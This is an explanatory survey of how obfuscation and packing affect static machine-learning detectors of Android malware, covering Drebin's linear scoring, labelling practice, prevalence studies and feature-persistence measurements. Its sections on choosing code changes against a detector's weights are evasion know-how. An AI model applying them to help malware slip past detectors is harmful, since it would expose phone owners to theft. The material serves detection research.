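# Code obfuscation and packing against learned static detection of Android malware

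## What does a static learned detector read in an Android app, and what is obfuscation?

Android malware is software that acts against the owner of the phone it runs on. It may send text messages to premium numbers, steal banking passwords or copy private data to a remote server. Security companies and researchers look for it in two ways. In dynamic analysis, they run an app in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and log its network traffic and system calls. In static analysis, they inspect the app's files without running it. Molina-Coronado, Ruggia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Light up that Droid!* that dynamic analysis takes a lot of resources and fails when an app contains code that evades the sandbox. Static analysis needs fewer resources, but changes to an app's code can defeat it.

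A static learned detector is a classifier, trained on a large set of labelled examples, that sorts apps into malicious and benign using only properties of their files. Obfuscation changes an app's code or resources to make analysis harder, and is intended to leave the app's behaviour unchanged. A packer goes further by storing the app's original code encrypted or compressed and adding a loader that restores it when the app runs. Both make detection harder because they alter the files the detector examines without changing the behaviour that makes an app malicious. Honest developers use these tools too, so a detector that treated every altered file as suspect would raise false alarms on ordinary banking apps and games.

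### The parts of an APK and the features they yield

An app reaches the phone as an APK (Android application package), which is a ZIP archive. One file inside it, the manifest, gives the operating system the app's package name, the permissions it requests (such as SEND_SMS, for sending text messages) and its components. Android has four kinds of component. Activities are screens, services do work in the background, broadcast receivers respond to system events, and content providers share data with other apps. Intent filters in the manifest specify the events that start a component. Malware often listens for BOOT_COMPLETED, the event sent after the phone restarts, so that its code can start before the user has opened the app.

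The code sits in one or more DEX files, which hold bytecode compiled from the developer's Java or Kotlin code. Bytecode keeps much of the original, including the names of classes, methods and fields, the text constants, and the calls to the Android API, the library of functions an app uses to reach the network or read the phone's identity number. The developer may add native code, which is machine code compiled from C or C++, in the lib folder if the app needs speed or direct access to hardware. The res folder holds compiled resources such as images, the assets folder holds raw files of any type, and the META-INF folder holds the developer's signing certificate. Android uses the signature to check that nobody has changed the files since signing. It does not verify who the signer is, so anyone can issue their own certificate, including someone who has altered another person's app.

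A classifier takes numerical input, so each of these parts has to be converted into a list of features. Molina-Coronado and colleagues identified seven families of static features in the literature and extracted all seven from one collection of apps.

| Feature family | Source in the APK | What one feature records | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Manifest | Whether the app declares a given permission | 683 |
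| Components | Manifest | Whether a given component name, hardware requirement or intent filter appears | 85,476 |
| API functions | DEX code | Whether the code calls a given API method | 66,118 |
| Opcodes | DEX code | How often a given pair of successive instructions occurs | 25,354 |
| Strings | App files | Whether a given text constant appears | 39,793 |
| File-related | Whole archive | Mostly, how many files of a given type the archive holds | 65,986 |
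| Ad hoc | Mainly code and certificate | Certificate details, use of reflection or cryptography, paths from sensitive data to an outlet | 35,387 |

An opcode identifies the operation a bytecode instruction performs, such as moving a value, calling a method or jumping, and pairs of opcodes roughly reflect a developer's habits. The ad hoc family consists of features taken from detectors that their designers had claimed were resistant to obfuscation.

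Developers choose much of this vocabulary themselves. The apps contained 2,425,892 different strings, and 98.5% of these occurred in fewer than 1% of the apps, so Molina-Coronado and colleagues discarded the rare ones. There are tens of thousands of component names because each developer invents new ones. But Android fixes the names of API methods and standard permissions, and an obfuscator that simply replaced them would break the app.

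Some detectors don't use a flat list of features. Graph-based detectors build the app's call graph, in which each method is a node and each call is an arrow from caller to callee, and take their features from its structure. Image-based detectors turn the bytes of the code into pixels and train an image classifier on the resulting pictures.

### From features to a verdict: Drebin

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector of the same name that was light enough to run on the phones of its day. It extracts eight sets of strings from each app. Four come from the manifest: hardware components, requested permissions, names of app components, and intent filters. The other four come from the DEX code: calls to permission-protected API methods, the permissions those calls actually use, calls often found in malware, and network addresses.

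Pooled over all the apps in the study, the eight sets held roughly 545,000 different strings. Drebin represents an app as a vector x with one position for each of these strings, 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it does not. Every position has a weight, and the weights form a second vector w. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, write the resulting score as

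f(x) = w·x + b

and the app counts as malware if f(x) is zero or more. Since x contains only zeros and ones, w·x is just the sum of the weights of the features present. The constant b does the work of a threshold. Arp and colleagues compare the same sum with a number t, which comes to setting b = −t.

The weights come from training a linear support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. With labels y = +1 for malware and y = −1 for benign apps, training minimises

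½ w·w + C Σ max(0, 1 − y f(x)),

where the sum runs over the training apps. An app adds to the sum if it lies on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, so that the model does not cling to accidents of the training set, and the constant C sets the balance between the two.

Arp and colleagues published average feature weights for several malware families, including FakeInstaller, which hid in repackaged copies of popular apps and sent messages to premium services. Its five strongest features were the call sendSMS (1.12), the permission SEND_SMS (0.84), the telephony hardware component (0.57), the call sendTextMessage (0.52) and the permission READ_PHONE_STATE (0.50), which add up to 3.55. If we ignore all other features and use an invented threshold of 3, an app with these five would be classified as malware. If the two calls were missing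 from the extracted features, the score would fall to 1.91 and the app would be classified as benign, even though it still sent messages.

Obfuscation can also raise a linear model's score. Drebin's list of suspicious calls includes some that hidden code needs, such as Cipher.getInstance(), which sets up encryption or decryption, and DexClassLoader.loadClass(), which loads code at run time. If training has given these calls a positive weight, obfuscation that introduces them raises the score. So whether obfuscation makes an app look more or less malicious to a linear model depends on which features it removes, which it adds, and the weights the model learned for them in training.

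In the original test of Drebin, Arp and colleagues used 123,453 benign apps and 5,560 malicious ones from 2010 to 2012. They trained it on about two thirds of the apps, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Drebin detected 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 1% of the benign apps. Arp and colleagues acknowledged that reflection and encrypted bytecode can hinder static analysis, and that renaming components between training and use can spoil features the model relies on.

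### Measuring detection

Suppose a test set of 1,000 apps contains 100 malicious ones, and a detector flags 90 of these along with 18 of the 900 benign apps. Its detection rate, the share of malicious apps it flags, is 90%. (Many papers call this the true positive rate or recall.) Its false positive rate, the share of benign apps it flags, is 18 out of 900, or 2%. Its precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, is 90 out of 108, or 83.3%. The F-score, also written F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, 2 × 0.833 × 0.90 / (0.833 + 0.90), or about 0.87.

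The F-score depends on the mix of apps. If the same detector scans 500 malicious and 500 benign apps at unchanged rates, it flags 450 of the malicious apps and 10 of the benign ones. Precision rises to 98% and the F-score to 0.94, although the detector has not improved. Published studies use different mixes. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, whereas the earlier benchmark TESSERACT had nine benign apps for every malicious one. You also can't tell from a drop in F-score whether a detector missed more malware or raised more false alarms, and both can happen with obfuscated apps, so it is useful to have the true and false positive rates separately. Even a small false positive rate matters, since at 1% a store that scans a million benign apps has 10,000 false alarms to clear.

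Detectors also become less accurate on apps newer than their training data. Haque and colleagues extracted Drebin's features from just over a million apps dated 2013 to 2025 and trained a linear support vector machine, the type of model Drebin uses, on those from 2013 and 2014. The F-score was 95% on held-out months of the same two years, but averaged 42% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The drop is probably due partly to obfuscation, which Haque and colleagues list among the causes of such drift, and partly to changes in the Android API and new malware families. A test that compared old unobfuscated apps with recent obfuscated ones would wrongly count the whole drop as an effect of obfuscation. Comparing each app with its own obfuscated version avoids this mistake.

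### Where the labels come from

Training and testing a detector both require apps already labeled as malicious or benign. Labeling a million apps by hand is impractical, so researchers usually rely on VirusTotal, an online service that scans a submitted file with many vendors' antivirus engines. According to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations in Online Malware Detection* (2025), a VirusTotal report contains results from more than 70 engines. The paper defines an app's maliciousness as the number of engines that flag it.

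VirusTotal does not turn that number into a verdict, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. Arp and colleagues called an app malicious if two of ten selected scanners flagged it. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a dataset of 1.34 million apps, recommends four or more engines. Haque and colleagues also require four, count only apps with no detections as benign, and discard those with one to three. Molina-Coronado and colleagues require seven. There is no standard for interpreting the scan results, as Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020) complain in *Maat*. In *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) surveyed the labelling methods of 115 papers because the engines often disagree.

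When Haque and colleagues raised the cut-off from four engines to ten, the malware in their collection fell from 369,906 apps to 155,376, a loss of 58%. A higher cut-off makes the labels more certain but excludes malware that few engines detect.

It is hard to know from engine counts alone how much malware that might be. *AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) relied on published expert reports rather than engine votes to collect 8,172 malware samples, then looked up how many engines flagged them. At least 42 engines flagged each sample in the Cookiethief family, but counts for the Gigabud family ranged from 44 down to zero. Under the usual rule, a Gigabud sample with a count of zero would enter a training set as a benign app.

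If obfuscation lowers the number of engines that flag a malicious app, this way of labelling will tend to put obfuscated malware in the discarded middle group or among the benign apps. The detector then trains on the remaining malware, which is easier to detect. The test set has the same gap, so the published detection rate would not show the problem.

### The techniques of obfuscation

*Android Code Protection via Obfuscation Techniques* (Faruki, Fereidooni and colleagues, 2017) restates for Android a formal definition of obfuscation that goes back to the computer scientist Christian Collberg and co-workers. An obfuscating transformation turns a program A into a program A′. If A ends normally, A′ must also end and produce the same output. If A crashes or never stops, A′ may or may not stop. Because the condition covers only output, the transformation can change the names, layout, size and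 sequence of instructions, which are what static features record.

Obfuscation tools often fail in practice. Molina-Coronado and colleagues ran three open-source obfuscators on their apps, and the average success rates were 85%, 55% and 28%. Many of the failures were errors in taking the APK apart or rebuilding it. Such experiments therefore cover only the apps that were obfuscated successfully.

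An example from a blog post by the security company Quarkslab helps distinguish the techniques. An app has a class named CreditCardProcessor with a method named validateLuhnChecksum, and a reader can infer most of the code's purpose from these two names.

Identifier renaming replaces the names of classes, methods and fields with meaningless ones. For example, a class might be renamed `a` and a method `b`. Methods that Android calls by name, such as `onCreate`, have to keep their names.

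String encryption encrypts text constants, such as the address of a payment server, and adds a routine that decrypts them when the app needs them. Similar encryption can cover images, asset files, native libraries or entire classes.

Reflection lets an app call a method by looking up its name, which is held as data, instead of calling it directly. For example, an app can use the Java runtime to look up the class CreditCardProcessor, find its method validateLuhnChecksum, and invoke it. A tool that lists direct calls will record the calls to the reflection functions but miss the method they invoke.

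Call indirection places intermediate methods between a caller and the method it calls. This adds nodes to the call graph and removes the direct edge from the caller to that method.

Junk code insertion adds instructions that do nothing or branches that the program never takes, and reordering rearranges blocks of code and reconnects them with jumps. Both change opcode sequences. Two heavier techniques restructure whole methods. Control-flow flattening cuts a method into blocks and routes every transition between them through a single dispatcher, so the code's structure no longer shows their original order. Code virtualization translates a method into a custom instruction set and ships an interpreter with the app, so a disassembler recovers little besides the interpreter.

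Packing is a drastic form of obfuscation. The packer encrypts or compresses the app's DEX code, stores it as data inside the APK and puts a loader in its place. At run time, the loader restores the original code and loads it through Android's own class-loading functions. Renaming and reflection change the app's code but leave it in a form that a feature extractor can still process. In a fully packed app, the extractor gets the loader's API calls, opcodes and strings from the DEX code. These features come from the packer and can be much the same in a game as in a banking trojan.

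### Why honest developers obfuscate

Anyone who downloads an app receives the complete program and can decompile it. Quarkslab describes three kinds of attack that this allows. Attackers can tamper with the app, for example to remove a licence check or gain extra powers in an online game. They can reverse engineer it to extract secret keys or a proprietary algorithm. They can also clone it, publishing a modified copy with their own advertising in another store. Obfuscation cannot stop a determined attacker, but it makes the work slower and more expensive, perhaps delaying the attacker until a new version of the app comes out.

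Many developers obfuscate without any of this in mind. R8, the standard optimiser in Android's build tools, routinely renames identifiers. Android Developers' *Enable app optimization with R8* gives the example of com.example.MyActivity becoming a.b.a, and explains that this makes the DEX file smaller. R8 does this only if the developer has switched on optimisation for the build, which Google recommends for release versions. Developers have a considerable incentive to do so. Weiss (2025), in *Use R8 to shrink, optimize, and fast-track your app*, reports that Reddit's Android app started 40% faster from cold and shrank by 14% once its developers had enabled R8 in full mode.

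R8 also deletes unused code, copies method bodies into the places that call them, and merges classes to make apps smaller and faster. It can therefore alter call graphs and opcode counts as well as names. This makes the distinction between clean and obfuscated apps less clear, and an experiment that uses store apps as its unmodified baseline may already include many of R8's changes.

### Obfuscation and adversarial examples

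An adversarial example is an app altered specifically to make a given classifier err. Demontis and colleagues distinguish it from obfuscation by what the attacker knows, and they rank five scenarios. In the first, the malware is unmodified. In the second, the attacker applies DexGuard, a commercial obfuscator built to protect legitimate apps, without using any knowledge of the detector. In the third, the attacker knows the feature set and has sample data similar to the detector's own. In the fourth, the attacker also knows the learning algorithm, which is enough to train a substitute model. In the fifth, the attacker knows the detector itself, including its weights.

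With such knowledge, evasion becomes an optimisation problem. Among all modifications that keep the malware working, the attacker looks for the one whose feature vector x′ has the lowest estimated score w·x′. Against a linear model like Drebin, the attacker starts with the features that have the largest weights, and a few changes may be enough. An obfuscator, by contrast, rewrites the code in the same way whatever the detector's weights are. It may change thousands of features that do not affect the verdict, and the score can fall, stay the same or rise.

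The attacker has less freedom than the formula allows. Demontis and colleagues explain that adding a feature is usually safe because an unused permission or an uncalled method does not affect how the app runs. Removing one is harder because malware without its SMS permission can no longer send text messages, and a mistake in hiding an API call can crash the app.

The same edit can belong to either category, depending on how it was chosen. Encrypting a network address removes a feature that Drebin uses, whether a developer did it to protect a server or a criminal did it after working out the weight Drebin gives that address. An attacker who watches a detector's verdicts and adjusts the app accordingly is using knowledge of the detector, even if every change comes from an ordinary obfuscator.

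## How common are obfuscation and packing in benign and malicious apps?

*Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild* (Blazquez and Tapiador, 2025) scanned 2,450,338 Android apps for traces of commercial and open-source protection tools. About 4% of the apps contained such a tool, according to Blazquez's (2026) summary on the Quarkslab blog. Other studies report that more than half of apps are obfuscated. The studies differ in what they count as obfuscation and which app stores they sample, and some of their methods are unreliable.

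### Packers and obfuscators by app store

Blazquez and Tapiador used APKiD, a tool that recognises protection products by the traces they leave in an APK. Analysts write a rule for each product in YARA, a pattern-matching language. A rule might match a particular sequence of bytes or a file name that the product always adds. APKiD had rules for 28 products: 16 packers, 7 obfuscators and 5 protectors (commercial kits that combine several defences).

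The scan found packers in 50,664 apps, obfuscators in 45,320 and protectors in 185. Quarkslab gives the sum, 96,169, as the number of apps with any protection, but some apps use more than one product, so the total probably counts those apps twice. The 1,452,762 apps that phone makers installed before sale distort the result more, because they make up 59% of the collection and almost never have protection. Without them, the protected share rises from 4% to about 9%.

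The rates vary enormously by source:

| Source of the apps | With a packer | With an obfuscator |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei AppGallery | 43% | 21% |
| Qihoo 360 store | 40% | 22% |
| Baidu store | 25% | 57% |
| Google Play | 0.59% | 2.65% |
| Preinstalled apps | 0.03% | 0.25% |
| F-Droid (open-source apps) | 0% | 0% |

Packers are more than 70 times as common in Huawei's store as in Google Play. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) describes the many independent stores that compete in China, where users cannot get apps from Google Play. *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that nearly 20% of the apps in Chinese markets are repackaged or cloned. This piracy gives developers a strong reason to protect their code. Several Chinese security companies also make packing easy by offering online services, free for individuals, that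 return a packed version of an uploaded APK.

Within Google Play, protection is most common in apps where money is at stake. APKiD found obfuscators in 7.07% of finance apps and 5.71% of games. Finance apps most often use the packer PromonShield and the obfuscator DexGuard, both commercial products from Western companies, whereas the most common packer overall is Jiagu, from the Chinese company 360 Security. Industry guidelines may contribute to the use of protection. According to *To Unpack or Not to Unpack* (2025), the Mobile Application Security Verification Standard calls for Android developers to build in protection against tampering.

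APKiD recognises only products for which somebody has written a rule, so it misses packers that developers or criminal groups wrote for their own use. It can also miss modified versions of known products, and Dong and colleagues warn that packing services may change their traces with each update. Blazquez describes APKiD's miss rate as unknown and probably significant. He also leaves open how much of the gap between Chinese stores and Google Play is real, since APKiD may detect products popular in China better than those popular elsewhere.

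The scan also leaves out most of the renaming that R8 performs in ordinary release builds. Blazquez advises analysts to expect little besides R8's renaming in most apps. The 2.65% for Google Play therefore measures the use of specialised products, not how many apps have meaningless class names.

### Packing in malware

APKiD recognised a packer in about 10% of recent malware samples in the same survey. Malgenome, a collection of malware from roughly 2009 to 2011, had practically none. Blazquez and Tapiador grouped apps by the Android version they were built for, a rough guide to an app's age. Protection became more common over the past decade, both in malware and in the collection as a whole, and packers were more common than obfuscators among malicious apps for every version.

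Malware authors mostly use the same packers as honest developers in China. Four Chinese packers, Jiagu, Tencent, Bangcle and Ijiami, account for 81% of the packed malware. PromonShield and Kony, which are common in finance apps, do not appear in the malware. Quarkslab attributes their absence to licensing, since the vendors sell only to enterprises. Three obfuscators account for 97% of the obfuscated malware. One is O-LLVM, an open-source compiler that obfuscates native code, and the other two are commercial.

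The 10% figure could be too low or too high. Criminals have more reason than most developers to write their own packers, and APKiD would miss these. Packed malware that no antivirus engine flags is also missing from most collections. But if the engines wrongly flag some harmless packed apps, those apps end up in the collections and inflate the rate.

### What the figure of 63.5% refers to

Dong and colleagues collected 114,560 Android apps in 2016 and 2017: 26,614 from Google Play, 65,666 from six Chinese stores and about 22,000 malware samples. They tested for four techniques separately and found identifier renaming in 63.5% of the malware, a lower share than in ordinary Chinese apps. The 63.5% figure is commonly reported as the share of Android malware that is obfuscated, but it covers only renaming.

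| Technique | Google Play | Chinese stores | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | 43.0% | 73.0% | 63.5% |
| String encryption | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.3% |
| Reflection | 48.3% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| Packing | 0.0% | 10.4% | 2.1% |

To detect renaming, Dong and colleagues split the names of an app's classes, methods and fields into runs of three characters and counted each run, because meaningless names produce unusual counts. They trained a support vector machine on 500 original open-source apps and 500 obfuscated versions. In testing, it missed only 0.6% of the obfuscated apps, and it detected all 200 apps from an obfuscator not used in training. The renaming figures are therefore fairly reliable for the apps in the collection.

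The packing figures are weaker because they rely on signatures for only six packing services, all Chinese. Dong and colleagues included these figures in their preprint but dropped packing from the conference version, published later in 2018.

More than a third of malware had readable names. Dong and colleagues inspected some of these samples by hand and give two explanations for this. Many came from beginners who did not know how to disguise their code. Others were probably harmless apps that antivirus engines had flagged because of a suspicious advertising library.

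### Why estimates for Google Play run from 3% to 66%

Estimates differ largely because some studies count renaming and others don't. APKiD's rates for packers and obfuscators in Google Play add up to about 3%. Studies that count renaming find rates from 25% to 66%, because Android's own build tools, formerly ProGuard and now R8, can do it.

The measured rate of obfuscation also depends heavily on whose code a study examines. Most apps contain libraries from other companies, for example to show advertisements, and many of these libraries are already obfuscated. Wermke, Reaves and colleagues (2018), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play*, measured the effect in 1,762,868 free apps. Their tool generated the sequence of names that ProGuard would assign (a, b, c and so on) and looked for the same pattern in each app. It found renamed code somewhere in 64.51% of the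 apps, but only 24.92% had renaming in their main package, the part of the code that carries the app's own identifier and that the developer must have written.

Google's advertising library alone brought renamed code into 681,102 apps. Dong and colleagues removed more than 12,000 common libraries before testing for renaming, which probably explains why their figure for Google Play, 43.0%, lies between the two from Wermke and colleagues. Removing known libraries leaves rarer ones in place, and checking only the main package misses any code the developer put elsewhere.

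The 24.92% figure is the better guide to how many developers chose to obfuscate. But a static detector usually extracts features from the whole APK, including libraries, so the 64.51% figure better reflects how often it encounters obfuscated code.

Scanning apps is a better way to measure obfuscation than asking developers. In a survey by Wermke and colleagues, 148 of 308 Android developers said they had obfuscated at least one app. The researchers then gave 70 developers two apps to obfuscate with ProGuard. Most managed the simple one, but 78% failed on the more realistic one, and 38% wrongly believed they had succeeded. Some apps in the stores may therefore be unobfuscated without their developers knowing.

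Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne (2025) give the highest recent estimate in *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store*. They trained classifiers on 37 features, such as the share of class names that are one letter long, and classified 56.25% of 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023 as obfuscated. The obfuscated share rose from an average of 53% in 2016 to 2018 to 62% in 2021 to 2023, and reached about 66% in 2023 alone. They classified each APK as a whole, so obfuscated libraries can cause an app to be counted as obfuscated.

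These overall rates look reasonable. Niroshan and colleagues labelled 50 random Google Play apps by hand, mainly by checking whether the names made sense, and judged 33 of them obfuscated. Their classifier detected 88% of those and flagged none of the other 17, so if anything it undercounts. It may also miss apps in which only a small library is obfuscated, because its features are percentages of all the names in an app.

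Their breakdown by technique is much harder to accept. Niroshan and colleagues report renaming in 99.62% of the obfuscated apps, changes to control flow (the order in which the code runs) in 81.04%, and string encryption in 62.76%. Yet they also attribute 40.92% of the obfuscated apps to ProGuard, which by their own description can only rename identifiers and optimise code. The main tool could therefore have changed the control flow or encrypted strings in at most 59.08% of the apps, which is less than either reported figure. Some of the excess could come from libraries obfuscated with a different tool, or from apps obfuscated with DexGuard, which offers all three techniques and which, they acknowledge, their classifier may mislabel as ProGuard. ProGuard's optimiser also changes the mix of instructions, which may trigger the control-flow classifier.

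Other studies of the same store give more reason for doubt. Niroshan and colleagues' numbers imply that about a third of all Google Play apps from 2016 to 2018 used string encryption, but Dong and colleagues found it in 0.0% of apps from 2016 and 2017. Niroshan and colleagues also attribute 36.64% of the obfuscated apps to Allatori, a commercial product. But when Wermke and colleagues asked 148 developers which obfuscators they had used, 144 named ProGuard or a similar tool, and no product outside that family came up more than once. Allatori may have become popular later, but Niroshan and colleagues report roughly the same share for it in their older apps. Until someone resolves these conflicts, the 56% is usable as an estimate of renaming, but the figures for string encryption and control-flow obfuscation are probably too high.

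Obfuscation rates also vary within a store. Niroshan and colleagues found obfuscation in about 93% of the 1,000 highest-ranked apps and in 80% of casino games. Wermke and colleagues, who counted renaming only in each app's main package, found it in half of the 160 apps with more than 100 million downloads, but in roughly a quarter of apps with under a million. A researcher who collects popular apps as benign examples will therefore get a much larger share of obfuscated apps than one who samples the store at random. Both studies covered only free apps.

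Some studies of "protected" apps measure defences against debugging and tampering rather than obfuscation or packing. Berlato and Ceccato looked for such defences in 14,173 Google Play apps from 2015 and 23,610 from 2019, and found at least one kind in 41% of them. By contrast, APKiD identified a protector in only 185 of 2.45 million apps. Many developers evidently add these defences without using a product that APKiD classifies as a protector. An app that checks for a debugger can still have readable names and strings, so the 41% figure doesn't show how much obfuscation a static detector will encounter.

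### Which techniques separate malware from benign apps?

Renaming is a poor indicator of malware. In Dong and colleagues' collection, it was more common in malware than in Google Play apps, but less common than in apps from Chinese stores. The style of renaming may be more informative. Benign apps mostly used the default names, such as a, b and aa, while some malware used accented characters or long strings of letters that look alike. Dong and colleagues do not give rates for these styles, so it is hard to know how many samples the styles would help identify.

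The presence of reflection is no more useful, as it appeared in about half the apps in all three groups. Its uses differ, though. Benign apps mostly use it to call functions that Android hides from developers, or to check whether a function exists on an older phone. In malware, one of the methods most often called through reflection was SmsManager.getDefault, which gives access to text messaging. Dong and colleagues also tried to work out from the code which method each reflective call would invoke. They succeeded for 65.7% of the calls in Google Play apps, 50.2% in apps from Chinese stores and 27.1% in malware, where most of the names passed to these calls came from decryption routines.

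*Characterizing the Use of Code Obfuscation in Malicious and Benign Android Apps* (Kargén, Mauthe and Shahmehri, 2023), a later study, supports this distinction. It examined over 200,000 malicious apps and 13,436 from Google Play, and found that reflection used as obfuscation is much more common in malware. A feature that records only whether an app uses reflection would lose this difference, though one that records whether the called method's name is readable might preserve it.

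String encryption distinguished malware from benign apps in 2016 and 2017, appearing in 5.3% of malware and 0.1% or less of benign apps. It would still have been of limited use to a detector, since almost 95% of the malware did not use it. It may have spread among benign apps since then, but the only large recent estimate, from Niroshan and colleagues, is doubtful.

There is very little evidence on control-flow obfuscation. Dong and colleagues left it out because the tools they tried altered less than 5% of an app's methods, and only in trivial ways. Kargén and colleagues describe their study as the first empirical one on the subject. Control-flow obfuscation is also the hardest of the common techniques to measure. *Evaluating LLMs for Obfuscation Detection and Classification in Android Apps* (Ferrari, Alecci and colleagues, 2026) reports that AndrODet, a well-known obfuscation detector,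 is 92% accurate for renaming, 81% for string encryption and only 68% for control flow. The large language models tested in the same paper recognised renaming reliably but had more trouble with reflection and call indirection.

Whether packing is more common in malware than in benign apps depends on where the benign apps come from. About 10% of recent malware is packed, which is about 17 times the rate in Google Play but less than a quarter of the rate in Huawei's store. Dong and colleagues found the same order in 2016 and 2017, when 0.0% of Google Play apps, 2.1% of malware and 10.4% of apps from Chinese stores had a packer. If the benign half of a training set comes only from Google Play, nearly all the packed apps in the set will be malicious, and a classifier can learn to treat the packer itself as evidence of malware.

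## Which obfuscation techniques change which features?

Each obfuscation technique alters only some parts of an APK. String encryption replaces text constants but leaves the permissions in the manifest unchanged, while junk code mainly changes instruction sequences. How much obfuscation weakens a detector therefore depends on which features the detector uses. The most detailed measurements come from Molina-Coronado and colleagues, who applied five techniques to the same apps and compared each app's features before and after.

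### The experiment

Molina-Coronado and colleagues took apps from AndroZoo, a research archive of more than 20 million APKs, and discarded any in which APKiD found signs of obfuscation. They obfuscated the rest with three open-source tools (DroidChameleon, AAMO and ObfuscAPK), applying one technique at a time. DroidChameleon failed at renaming and AAMO failed at encryption, but the other 13 combinations of tool and technique produced more than 95,000 obfuscated apps. The final set of unobfuscated originals contained 4,749 benign and 4,067 malicious apps.

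They trained a separate random forest on each of the seven feature families. A random forest is a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. The training set consisted of 2,556 originals for which no technique had worked with every tool. The other 6,260 originals formed the clean test set, and their obfuscated versions formed the obfuscated test set. The classifiers were therefore trained without obfuscated examples.

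On unobfuscated apps, the classifier that used API functions detected 92.8% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.1% of the benign apps. Strings did almost as well, with 90.7% detection and 8.2% false positives. Permissions reached 86.7% detection with 15.6% false positives, and opcodes reached 88.4% with 25.2%. File-related features were barely better than guessing, since they flagged 26.5% of the malware and 19.7% of the benign apps.

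The first measure of damage is persistence, the share of an app's feature values that stay the same after obfuscation, averaged over all apps. For features that are either present or absent, this is the Jaccard index. If A is the set of features in the original app and B the set in its obfuscated version, then

persistence = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an app contains 200 strings, and encryption leaves 6 of them readable and adds 10 new ones. The two versions share 6 of 210 distinct strings, so persistence is 6/210, or about 0.029. New features lower persistence, as lost ones do. For features that hold counts, such as opcode pairs, persistence is the share of counts that match exactly, so a change from 50 to 51 lowers it as much as a change from 50 to 500.

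The table gives the lowest and highest persistence among the tools that could apply each technique. The encryption column covers asset files and native libraries as well as strings.

| Feature family | Renaming | Junk code and reordering | Call indirection | Reflection | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | 0.972–1 | 1 | 1 | 0.799–1 | 1 |
| Components | 0.219–0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
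| API functions | 0.480–0.717 | 1 | 0.489–0.718 | 0.407–0.985 | 0.994–0.999 |
| Opcodes | 0.985–0.993 | 0.107–0.269 | 0.832–0.970 | 0.826–0.979 | 0.959–0.982 |
| Strings | 0.995–1 | 1 | 1 | 0.897–1 | 0.009–0.028 |
| File-related | 0.895–0.993 | 0.803–0.987 | 0.791–0.983 | 0.845–0.987 | 0.923–0.926 |
| Ad hoc | 0.923–0.942 | 0.345–0.655 | 0.409–0.667 | 0.850–0.888 | 0.920–0.922 |

### Identifier renaming

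Renaming a component's class changes the manifest as well as the DEX code, because the manifest refers to each component by its class name. ObfuscAPK renamed many of these classes, and the persistence of component features fell to 0.219. AAMO left nearly all of these features unchanged (0.999).

Obfuscation leaves the names of standard permissions unchanged, but it can change custom permissions, which developers declare for their own apps, because their names may include a class name. Persistence for the whole permissions family was still at least 0.972.

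API functions should also survive renaming, but their persistence fell to 0.480 with ObfuscAPK and 0.717 with AAMO. Molina-Coronado and colleagues traced this to apps that carry their own copies of Android or Java library code. The tools renamed classes in these copies that the feature extractor had counted as part of the API.

String persistence was at least 0.995, even though renaming changes the strings in a DEX file. According to the Android Open Source Project's specification, the file keeps all its strings in a single list, which includes both the names of classes and methods and the text constants that the code uses. However, the feature set left out rare strings, which probably included most names that only one developer used.

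Renaming also has a small side effect on opcodes. The DEX format sorts its list of methods by class and method name, so new names can reorder the methods. Molina-Coronado and colleagues found that this reordering changed the counts of some opcode pairs, mainly those involving method calls.

Ordinary release builds keep some readable names. Android Developers' *About keep rules* explains that R8 cannot detect when an app looks up a class or method by name, through reflection or from native code. If R8 renames one of these, the app may crash, so developers have to write keep rules for the names that must not change. A broad rule can exempt a whole package from renaming.

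### Junk code, reordering and call indirection

Junk code and reordering mostly affect opcodes. *Testing Android Malware Detectors Against Code Obfuscation*, the paper that introduced AAMO, explains that these techniques are meant to defeat signatures based on short instruction sequences. Adding a jump or an empty instruction breaks up existing pairs of adjacent instructions and creates new ones. In tests by Molina-Coronado and colleagues, only 11% to 27% of the opcode values stayed the same. The obfuscated apps had many more jump and call instructions, and their APKs were larger. Permissions, components, API functions and strings did not change.

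Persistence was also low for the ad hoc features, between 0.345 and 0.655. Many of them depend on following sensitive data through the code, for example from a database query to a log, and extra branches make this harder. Molina-Coronado and colleagues stopped the analysis after 15 minutes per app, so some paths may be missing only because the longer code took too long to analyze.

Call indirection normally keeps an app's API calls but moves them into intermediate methods. For example, if a method named `sendReport` called `sendTextMessage` directly, it now calls an intermediate method that calls `sendTextMessage`. A list of the API methods the app calls still includes `sendTextMessage`, but the call graph no longer has an edge to it from `sendReport`.

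API persistence still fell to between 0.489 and 0.718, in this case because the tools added hundreds of intermediate methods per class. Some were in copies of Android library classes, and the extractor counted those as new API functions. Opcode persistence fell less, to 0.832 at worst, although the extra calls made some instruction pairs more frequent.

The experiment probably understates how much call indirection affects graph-based detectors. None of the seven feature families describes the shape of the whole call graph, which call indirection is designed to change. The ad hoc features come closest because they include data paths that cross several methods, and their persistence fell to between 0.409 and 0.667.

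### Reflection

A DEX file lists every method that its code refers to, including methods that belong to Android. An app that calls sendTextMessage directly therefore has an entry for it in this list. If the app calls it through reflection instead, the name becomes a text constant, and the entry disappears unless a direct call remains elsewhere in the app.

Replacing a direct call with reflection adds visible calls to Class.forName, getDeclaredMethod and Method.invoke. It also adds the names of the hidden class and method as new strings, which lowered string persistence to about 0.9 with two of the tools. A feature extractor that searches strings for API names could still find sendTextMessage.

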